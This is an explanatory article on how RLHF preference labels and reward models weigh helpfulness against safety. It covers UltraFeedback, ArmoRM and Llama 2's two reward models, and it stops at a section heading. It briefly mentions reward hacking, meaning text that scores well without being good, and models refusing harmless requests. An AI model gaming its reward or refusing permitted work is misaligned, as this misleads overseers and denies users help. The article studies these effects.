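# How the scoring rubric decides which AI response is preferred: helpfulness scorers and safety scorers on the same answers

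## How a pair of responses gets a verdict

To build an AI chatbot, developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Then they train it further on comparisons. Someone picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred one. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two responses are a response pair, the choice between them is a verdict, and a verdict stored in a dataset is a preference label, usually with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

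A scorer is any person or model that scores responses or picks between them, and its rubric is the standard it uses to decide which is better, whether or not anyone has written it down. Two scorers can prefer different responses from the same pair if one uses a rubric that mainly rewards doing what the user asked and the other uses one that mainly rewards avoiding harm.

### From labels to a score

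OpenAI described the best-known early version of the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 labelled pairs. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. Collection has become more careful since. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent annotations for each of over 40,000 pairs, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. They kept the three closest annotations and discarded the pair if even those were far apart.

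The next step is to train a reward model on the labels. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of the next word. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the two responses score r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

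The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the chance that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

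Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the labels as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average penalty. The gap therefore reflects how reliably annotators favor a response, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. Bai and colleagues tested reward models on held-out pairs and found that those trained only on helpfulness labels matched the predicted percentages very closely.

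The score then guides the language model's training. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a language model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce text that scores well without being good. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so whatever rubric the contractors had used in their rankings now affected the scores of responses none of them had read. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but it still depends on the labels and the rubric behind them.

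### Where the rubric comes in

The criteria for a verdict are most visible in the instructions to annotators. Anthropic ran two tasks, one asking for the "more helpful and honest" response and one for the "more harmful", and mostly let crowdworkers decide what those words meant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions include a rule for pairs in which the criteria conflict. The more truthful and harmless output should usually win, except when the other output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside high-stakes areas such as medicine or law.

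Few instructions are that explicit, though those in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) go further by giving crowdworkers numerical weights for helpfulness and verbosity (0.7071 each) to apply when the two conflict. For GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work, the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no mention of how to rank conflicting objectives. Some projects deliberately have no common standard. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, uses pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people, so each voter applies their own unknown standard.

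A rubric also influences verdicts through a reward model's training data. The model is trained only on texts and labels, not the annotators' instructions, so it has to infer the rubric from their choices and can learn only the distinctions present in the pairs. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves a reward model trained on the data with few examples in which safety determines the preferred response.

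Finally, the rubric can be a written prompt that instructs an AI judge, a language model, to score or compare responses. This kind of rubric can be read directly. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reproduces two such prompts. The one for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, lists instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and overall quality, but has no safety criterion. The one for Anthropic's data begins with helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), the judge must pick the more harmless response and may consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses separate prompts to score helpfulness and harmfulness from 1 to 10, so the developer has to combine the scores. Many judge prompts list several criteria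 without weights, so a judge could weight them in many different ways and still follow the prompt.

### What counts as agreement

The simplest way to compare two scorers is by their agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they pick the same response. If there are no ties, a scorer choosing by fair coin flip would agree with any other scorer 50% of the time on average, so the baseline for unrelated scorers is 50% rather than zero.

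An agreement rate p measured on n independent pairs also has sampling error, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). When p is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points on 100 pairs and 0.5 points on 10,000. An observed rate of 54% is therefore consistent with chance on 100 pairs, but very strong evidence of a real, if weak, relation on 10,000.

People often disagree about which response is better. In 2022, OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which they called poor. Annotators comparing dialogues in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) agreed 65.1% of the time, and *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement of nearly 80%.

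Agreement figures depend on how a study treats ties and whether it filters its labels. In the dialogue study, agreement falls to 47.4% when ties count as a third option, but the chance level also falls, to about 35%. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, but they computed it after removing outlying annotations and the most disputed pairs. On unfiltered labels, ordinary human agreement is around 70%, so a scorer that matches one person's labels at that rate may be doing about as well as another person would.

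### Three reasons why scorers disagree

If two scorers agree on 66% of pairs, that figure alone is nearly useless for explaining why they disagree on the other 34%, because at least three different situations produce the same figure.

The scorers might share a rubric and disagree because both are noisy. If each misses its own settled verdict 22% of the time, at random, they will agree on about 66% of pairs. Asking the same scorer twice can detect this noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalized chatbot answers, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Treating those cases as independent gives a standard error of more than 5 points, but the true error is larger because only ten people made the judgments. If the figure is roughly right, we would not expect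 two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency to agree more often than that.

Noise should also affect verdicts most when the two responses are close. Participants who first called one response "much better" repeated their answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who first said "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but because the samples are small, it is only about 1.4 standard errors. This noise favors neither helpfulness nor safety, and averaging over more annotators reduces it.

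Or the scorers might disagree because one is worse at the job. A scorer with a 10% error rate and another with a 30% error rate also agree on 66% of pairs. Testing both on pairs with a known answer can reveal this, because one will do clearly better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built part of their benchmark, RewardBench, this way, pairing correct code with buggy code. A weaker scorer's errors need not be random. Bai and colleagues describe a hand-written pair about US presidential elections in which one response admits ignorance and the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models strongly favored the fluent one. A scorer that favors confident prose will make errors in the same direction, and adding annotators with the same bias will not fix them.

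The third possibility is that both scorers are consistent and skilled but apply different rubrics. Suppose they agree on every ordinary pair and disagree on every pair where helpfulness and safety conflict. If such pairs make up 34% of the data, the agreement rate is again 66%. Each scorer would repeat its own verdicts if asked again, all the disagreements would be on the conflicting pairs, and the same scorer would always prefer the safer response. Agreement on those pairs can fall far below 50%, which random error cannot cause if both scorers do at least as well as chance. Adding annotators does not help, but rewriting the instructions should.

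Real data mix all three. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a hand-sorted sample of these disagreements, factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75%. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may miss, figured in 14% and 24% in the two datasets. Some disagreements were about whether refusing was right at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) similarly traces disagreement among experts who rated the safety of mental health responses to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

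Standard statistical tools can hide differences in rubrics. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that current models of annotator competence treat the consensus as correct, so a minority with a defensible rubric looks like a group of bad annotators. In the harm ratings analyzed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, so they did not divide neatly into reliable and unreliable. The clearest evidence for a difference in rubrics comes from having the same scorer judge the same pair by different standards.

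### A worked conflict pair

A conflict pair is a response pair in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. In one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A lists some. Response B states that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A leads by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety, and that everyone accepts those scores. There is still no winner. The scorer has to combine the two numbers, and the simplest way is to give safety a weight w between 0 and 1 and helpfulness the remainder, 1 − w. Response A then wins only if

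2(1 − w) > 3w

that is, if w is below 0.4. With w at 0.2, A comes out ahead by 1 point, and if that total is a Bradley-Terry score the chance of a verdict for A is 73%. With w at 0.5, A is behind by half a point and its chance is 38%. Neither response has changed by a word.

A trade-off rule doesn't have to be a fixed weight. A should win this pair under OpenAI's instructions for training labels, which put helpfulness first. But B should win under OpenAI's instructions for final evaluations, because A's 3-point deficit in safety is more than slight. B also wins under the harmless-first judge prompt, and would still win if the safety gap were only a tenth of a point.

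The verdict on a conflict pair therefore reflects w at least as much as it reflects the two responses. This is a problem for anyone who reads a reward model's score as a measure of a single quality. The dataset stores only "chosen" and "rejected". A label for A implies that the annotator's w was below 0.4 only if the annotator saw A as 2 points more helpful and 3 points less safe. An annotator who saw the same helpfulness gap but thought A was only 1 point less safe would choose it at any w below two-thirds.

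## UltraFeedback's labels re-scored by three reward models

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used public sources of preference labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues built it using GPT-4 instead of human annotators (*UltraFeedback*, 2024). The raw version still contains the scores behind every label, so anyone can see which qualities counted toward it. A 2026 study checked whether a safety-leaning scorer would have picked the same responses.

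### How GPT-4 scored the responses

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, including ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, standard language tasks and questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, so many prompts got answers of very uneven quality. To vary the responses further, they gave each model a random principle to follow, written to bring out one of the qualities they planned to score.

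GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses to a prompt at once, along with a written description of what each score meant, and had to explain each score it gave. In a separate request for each response, GPT-4 also wrote a critique and gave an overall score of up to 10.

None of these scores measures safety. Cui and colleagues also left out safety-oriented conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical output when prompted adversarially. Although the criteria didn't require it, GPT-4 may have marked down some dangerous answers, for instance under helpfulness, because its own training discouraged them.

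To check GPT-4's judgment, three students compared 400 response pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more than the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Ties counted as a third option, so agreement by chance would be 33%.

### From four scores to one label

Direct preference optimization needs pairs of responses, not scores. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B chatbot, converted UltraFeedback's scores into pairs. It averaged each response's four scores, labeled the response with the highest average "chosen", and labeled one of the other three, drawn at random, "rejected". It dropped the remaining two responses and all the scores. People usually call the result the binarized version of UltraFeedback.

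Suppose the four averages are 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2. The response with 4.75 is "chosen", and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being "rejected". The two scores in the stored pair might differ by 2.75 points or by only 0.25, but the label is the same. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response at random, rather than always taking the worst one, to encourage diversity and make the training task harder. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object that reducing scores to a binary label discards useful information, since a pair scored 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3.

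The rule for choosing the preferred response also has two versions. Tunstall and colleagues describe choosing the response with the highest mean score, but according to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the binarized dataset on Hugging Face uses the highest overall score, which was given with the critique. Argilla, a data annotation company, likewise reports that Zephyr used the critique scores.

Some of UltraFeedback's critique scores were wrong. While browsing the data, Argilla's staff found responses with an overall score of 10 and a highly negative critique. They traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and, while working on a fix, rebuilt the labels from the mean of the four aspect scores. This changed the chosen response in about half of all cases.

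The 2,000 faulty scores could affect at most about 3% of the 64,000 prompts, so nearly all the changes must come from the switch of rule. Ties presumably account for some of them, because GPT-4's scores are coarse and two responses can easily share the top one. Still, 50% is a lot for two summaries of one judge's opinion, since two unrelated rules would pick different winners from four responses 75% of the time. A changed winner doesn't always reverse a stored pair, because the new winner may be one of the two responses left out of it. But about one time in three it will be the "rejected" response, so at least a sixth of the stored pairs would reverse or become ties.

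Argilla then trained its own model, Notus-7B, on the new labels, otherwise following Zephyr's recipe. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference smaller than the standard error of about one point. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Changing half the winners barely changed either score, which suggests that many of the swapped responses were about equally good, at least by GPT-4's standards.

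Cui and colleagues have some evidence for the aspect scores. They trained two otherwise similar reward models, one on aspect scores and one on overall scores, and tested them on human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, which were not in either model's training data. The aspect-score model matched the human label on 65.2% of pairs, and the overall-score model on 62.0%. Both versions of the rule leave safety out, though.

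### The 500-pair study

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, checked how often three scorers picked the response labeled "chosen" in 500 random pairs from the binarized dataset. One scorer was Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model not trained on UltraFeedback. The other two came from ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues. They were ArmoRM's default score and the output of its safety head, one of 19 heads that each estimate a single named attribute.

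| Scorer | Pairs matching the label, out of 500 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 365 | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, default score | 373 | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety head | 226 | 45.2% |

The study interprets the labels as encoding a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal notion of quality, because helpfulness-leaning scorers reproduce the labels and a safety-leaning scorer does not. It connects this to an argument by Sorensen and colleagues that RLHF reduces people's conflicting values to a single number. The three agreement rates are the main evidence, and four supporting analyses on UltraFeedback and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, give more detail about what the labels encode.

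*Helpful or Safe?* places the value choice at the point where four scores are combined into one label, but safety was never among the four, so keeping all of them would not have preserved it. If one response complies with a dangerous request and another refuses, the compliant one might score 4 for honesty and 5 for the other three aspects, for an average of 4.75. The refusal might score 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for instruction following and 2 for helpfulness, for an average of 3.25. The compliant response wins unless the weighting very heavily favors honesty. If the labels contain a value judgment about safety, Cui and colleagues made most of it when they chose what GPT-4 should score.

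The two high figures are about what one would expect from a general-purpose reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used another such model, FsfairX, to check the labels in five public preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, FsfairX's scores matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The paper suggests that some labels are arbitrary or separate nearly identical responses, problems that random selection of the "rejected" response would make more common. So the labels are noisy even for scorers with a broadly similar rubric. Skywork and ArmoRM's default score disagree with the labels on roughly 26% of pairs, but those disagreements needn't involve values.

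### ArmoRM's heads and gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM from a Llama-3 8B language model that four of the five, working with other co-authors, had already turned into an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They froze the parameters of this backbone and added a linear layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into 19 numbers, called the attribute heads.

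Each head predicts one rating from one dataset. Five predict UltraFeedback's scores, including the overall score. Five predict human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, such as coherence and verbosity, and five more predict ratings of computer code. Three predict overall quality ratings from other sources. The last is the safety head, trained on about 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of responses labeled safe or unsafe.

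Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all ratings to a scale of 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0, and fitted the heads to minimize the squared error of their predictions. Each response was used to fit only the heads for which it had a rating, so the safety head's weights come entirely from BeaverTails. Its output roughly estimates the probability that a BeaverTails annotator would mark the response safe.

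Nineteen numbers still don't give a verdict. ArmoRM combines them with a gating network, a small neural network that takes in the backbone's representation of the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights. No weight is negative and together they add up to 1. The total score is

R = g₁r′₁ + g₂r′₂ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉

where g is a weight and r′ is a head's score after a correction for length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the heads' scores rose with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback.

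Suppose that only two heads matter. Response A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.05, as it might for a math problem, A wins by 0.775 to 0.615. If it gives safety a weight of 0.6, as it might for a question about poisons, B wins by 0.78 to 0.50. B wins whenever the weight on safety is above 0.25. The gate is therefore a trade-off rule, like the weight w in the dog-training example, except that it varies with the prompt.

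Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on about a million labeled pairs from ten datasets, with roughly a third from UltraFeedback and others from safety-related collections. The complete model picked the correct response on 92.2% of the safety pairs in RewardBench, the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues. That result is for the gated score, but the 500-pair study used the safety head without the gate, which amounts to giving safety a weight of 1 on every prompt.

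### 226 out of 500

The safety head matched the label on 226 of the 500 pairs (45.2%), while a fair coin would match it on 250 on average. The standard error around 50% is 2.24 points, so 45.2% is about 2.1 standard errors below chance. A coin would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, in roughly 3% of samples, consistent with the reported p-value of 0.033. The 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 41% to just under 50%.

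The safety head leans only slightly against the labels. A scorer that always picked the opposite of ArmoRM's default score would have matched them on 25.4% of pairs, far below the safety head's rate. Even if the true rate were exactly 45.2%, a second sample of 500 pairs would reach p < 0.05 only about 57% of the time. Scoring more pairs would easily settle whether the lean is real. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) puts the binarized training set at 61,100 pairs, and scoring all of them would cut the standard error to 0.2 points.

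It is much more certain that the safety head and the default score behave differently. The default score matched 147 more labels than the head did, so the two must have picked different winners in at least 147 pairs, or 29% of the sample. Both use the same backbone, so a weaker language model can't explain the difference. They differ in the rating each learned to predict and in how ArmoRM combines those ratings.

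But that finding alone doesn't show a clash of values, because random guessing would also match far fewer labels than ArmoRM's default score. The evidence that the labels go against safety, rather than being unrelated to it, is that the 45.2% agreement is 4.8 points below the 50% expected by chance. The distinctive part of the study's interpretation depends on what produced that gap.

### What else could produce the tilt

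Conflict pairs can explain the safety head's 45.2% agreement with the labels only if the sample contains enough of them. Suppose the head always picks the safer response in a conflict pair, the label always favors the more helpful one, and the head matches the label half the time on all other pairs. Conflict pairs would then have to make up 9.6% of the data, or 48 of the 500, to produce that figure. If the head instead matches the label on 55% of the other pairs, conflict pairs would have to make up almost 18%.

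Either share seems high for a dataset whose creators left out safety conversations. Djuhera and colleagues classified 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts as information seeking and much of the rest as math, coding, creative writing and reasoning. They also annotated the prompts for safety but treated safety as a low-impact factor. Some of the conversations that users shared online probably contain hazardous requests. Milder conflicts may be more common, as when a detailed medical answer is both more useful and riskier than a vague one. Reaching one pair in ten would still take many such cases.

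*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with direct preference optimization on one objective and then on another, to see whether the later stage damaged what the model had already learned. With Anthropic's separate harmlessness and helpfulness data, there was partial degradation. With UltraFeedback's objectives, training on one improved the other. This is indirect evidence that UltraFeedback's aspects are compatible with each other, but none of them is safety, so the result doesn't show how often helpful responses in the dataset are unsafe.

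A direct test would start by identifying the conflict pairs, in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Annotators could rate each response separately for helpfulness and safety without seeing the label, and researchers could then calculate how often the safety head agrees with the labels on the conflict pairs and on the rest. If the study's reading is right, agreement should be far below 50% on the conflict pairs and at or above 50% elsewhere. Even if only 1% of the training set were conflict pairs, there would be about 600 of them, more than in the original sample. If agreement were just as low on pairs about cooking or algebra, safety would be a very unlikely explanation.

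Another possibility is that the head provides almost no information on most of these prompts. Two answers to an algebra question are both safe, and the head might score them 0.97 and 0.96. An agreement rate treats that difference the same as one between 0.97 and 0.10. The head learned from responses selected to include offensive content, so tiny differences between harmless answers may reflect wording, format or noise. Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced the gate partly because safety is less relevant when a prompt asks for help with math.

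An uninformative head should agree with the labels 50% of the time, however, so this explains why the figure is near chance but not why it is below. Sampling error or a bias in those tiny differences would have to explain the shortfall. Sorting the pairs by the size of the head's score gap would help test whether the head really prefers safer responses. If it does, most of its disagreement with the labels should occur where the gap is large, and agreement should drift toward 50% as the gap shrinks. Another useful check would be whether the bare head, without its gate, picks the safer response in pairs where the answer is known.

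Length bias could push the safety head's agreement with UltraFeedback's labels below 50% if the labels tend to favor longer responses and the head favors shorter ones. Suppose the longer response is "chosen" in 60% of pairs. A head that picked the shorter response 74% of the time, and was otherwise indifferent, would match the labels on about 45% of pairs. A safety head could well have such a bias, because a short answer gives a model less room to write something unsafe. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most heads favored verbose responses, and if the safety head is one of them, length would push its agreement with length-favoring labels above 50%. Comparing only responses of similar length would remove the effect in either direction, as would using the length-corrected score r′, if the correction works as intended.

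*Helpful or Safe?* describes its three scorers as independent reward models, but two of them are outputs of ArmoRM and share a backbone. ArmoRM also trained on UltraFeedback, using about 240,000 rated responses for its heads and 340,000 pairs for its gate. That data may include some of the 500 examples the study sampled. Its 74.6% therefore partly measures how well ArmoRM learned the kind of labels it had already seen.

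This overlap does little harm to the result for helpful-leaning scorers. Skywork's model, which never trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels almost as often, and the 1.6-point difference is within sampling error. The overlap is a bigger problem for the safety head. Its own weights come from BeaverTails, but it uses representations from a backbone already trained on a broad mixture of preference data. Those representations may already emphasize whatever made responses win in general-purpose datasets. The evidence for a safety-leaning disagreement also comes entirely from this one head, and so depends on the definition of safety used in one dataset. A second safety scorer with a different backbone and different training data would show whether the tilt is specific to BeaverTails. A better test would use a single AI judge to score each pair twice, once with a helpfulness rubric and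 once with a safety rubric, so that only the rubric changes.

These explanations could all be true, and the study's interpretation could be right about a small part of the data while the rest is mostly noise. The 500 pairs are good evidence that UltraFeedback's labels don't track safety as BeaverTails defines it, but weak evidence that the labels favor unsafe responses.

### Olmo's preference training

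If preference labels do favor helpfulness at the expense of safety, training on them should make models less safe. *Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 analysis, tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, through each stage of its training and found this pattern. The base model was unsafe, and two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, made it safer. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference labels, then made it less safe again.

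Olmo's preference data differ from UltraFeedback, so this can't confirm the study's interpretation of the 500 pairs. The analysis also treats values as safer when more of the examples behind them are refusals. A fall on that measure could mean that the model had become more willing to help with dangerous requests, or equally that fine-tuning had made it refuse harmless requests and preference training had partly reversed this.

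## Llama 2's separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

UltraFeedback contains no safety scores, so checking its labels against a safety rubric required a scorer trained on other data. For Llama 2, a family of open language models released in 2023, Meta collected helpfulness and safety labels separately and trained a reward model on each set. It published both models' scores for some of the same responses, along with the rule that combined them. Llama 2 is long out of date, but with this information, readers can still trace a conflict pair from scores to verdict.

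### Two tasks for annotators

Anthropic had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, argue that this makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. A single model has to learn both which response is better and whether the prompt is an attempt to get something harmful, because a refusal that suits one prompt can be useless for another.

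For both helpfulness and safety, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and had to pick one. They then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons over 14 weekly batches.

Annotators judged helpfulness by how well a response fulfilled the request. For safety, annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe behavior, then picked the safest response using guidelines that covered crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Under the guidelines, a good response should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then add further information if possible. A bare refusal would not meet that standard, so Meta's safety rubric already included some helpfulness.

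Safety annotators also marked whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety data, the chosen response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded all pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that "safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans".

This is a claim about what people prefer, but Meta excluded the pairs in which an annotator had preferred the unsafe response to a safe one. Many of those choices were probably mistakes, since the task was to choose the safest response. But in some, the annotator may have thought that a much more useful response was worth a slight risk. In Meta's remaining safety data, no safe response is ranked below an unsafe one, however small the risk or large the difference in usefulness. Meta had therefore settled that trade-off before it trained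 either reward model. The three percentages add up to 100%, so they describe the data after the exclusion and don't show how many pairs Meta removed.

### Training the two reward models

Meta started both reward models from versions of its chat model because a reward model that knew less than the chat model might reward invented facts.

It also subtracted a margin from the difference between the two scores before computing the Bradley-Terry penalty. The margin was larger when the annotator had expressed a stronger preference. In one version, it was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A chosen response that leads by 1 point would ordinarily incur a penalty of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the lead counts as zero and the penalty is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The gap then partly reflects how strongly annotators favor a response. In a test on the helpfulness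 model, this version raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

The two models had different rubrics but overlapping training data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model trained on 90% Meta safety comparisons and Anthropic harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues found that the helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

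### How each model did on the other's pairs

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested both reward models on the helpfulness and safety pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the annotator's preferred response higher.

| Reward model | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, "significantly better" | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, "significantly better" |
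|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

Each model beat the other on its own kind of pair, but the helpfulness model nearly matched the safety model on safety pairs. It trailed by 1.7 points overall and by 4.4 points where the annotator had a strong preference. The safety model did much worse on helpfulness pairs, trailing by 16.1 points where the preference was strong.

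These figures also limit how often the two models can disagree. On the "significantly better" safety pairs, the safety model was wrong 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%, so they agreed on at least 84% of those pairs, even if they never made the same mistake. Across all safety pairs, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 27%, and if their errors were independent, they would agree on about 54%. So the models agree on most of the easy safety cases, but their accuracies don't show how often they agree on close ones. Close pairs also became more common as Llama 2 improved.

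The safety model's accuracy was 64.5% overall but varied widely by type of pair. It picked the preferred response 94.3% of the time when that response was safe and the other was not, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Weighting these figures by each type's share of the safety data gives 64.7%, close to the overall figure. The model was therefore very good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, but only slightly better than chance at choosing between two safe or two unsafe responses. If ArmoRM's safety head has the same weakness, we would expect it to be close to chance on most of UltraFeedback, where both responses are usually harmless.

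Overlapping training data probably explains much of the helpfulness model's success on safety pairs. Meta also tested SteamSHP-XL, a reward model that Stanford researchers had trained to predict which response people would find more helpful. It matched 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 43.8% of Meta's safety labels and 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Random guessing would match about 50%, so these results suggest that its rubric often favored the less safe response. Meta's helpfulness model, whose training data included safety comparisons, matched 62.8% of Meta's safety labels and 71.0% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels.

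Meta took the cross-test as support for training two models, since each did best on its own kind of pair. But the test doesn't compare them with a single model trained on all the data, so it can't show how much the split improved accuracy.

### Responses that split the two models

Touvron and colleagues give two examples of responses that the two reward models scored very differently. In the first, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. The response explains how the organizers attract investors, forge documents and pay early investors with later investors' money, then warns that such schemes are illegal. The safety model gave it 0.21 and the helpfulness model gave it 0.98. In the second, a user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The response refuses, explains why and suggests seeking financial help. The safety model gave it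 0.95 and the helpfulness model gave it 0.20.

Meta picked these examples to illustrate the conflict, so they don't show how common it is. They also respond to different prompts, so they aren't a response pair. We need several answers to the same prompt to see whether the two reward models rank them in opposite orders.

In another experiment, Meta trained six versions of the chat model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share, from 0% to 100%, of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. In one test prompt, a user taking part in a comedy roast asked for some "hilariously spicy" jokes. The paper gives helpfulness and safety scores for five of the six answers.

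| Safety data used | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insulting jokes and a note not to hurt anyone's feelings | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Insulting jokes and a similar note | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, followed by some gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal, with advice on kinder humor | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal, with similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

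Five answers make ten possible pairs, and the two models give the same answer the higher score in only two of them. Both score the 10% answer above the 1% answer and the 50% answer above the 100% answer.

Two of those eight disagreements are minor, because the safety scores of the 25% answer differ from those of the 50% and 100% answers by only 0.03 and 0.02. The other six are unlikely to be noise. Each pairs insulting jokes with an answer that opens with a refusal. The safety model scores the refusal at least 0.73 higher, while the helpfulness model scores the jokes at least 0.17 higher. The 20% agreement rate applies only to this prompt, which Meta selected to show the effect of adding safety data. Still, two models that agree on at least 84% of clear-cut safety pairs can disagree on most pairs for a single request.

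### Meta's rule for combining the scores

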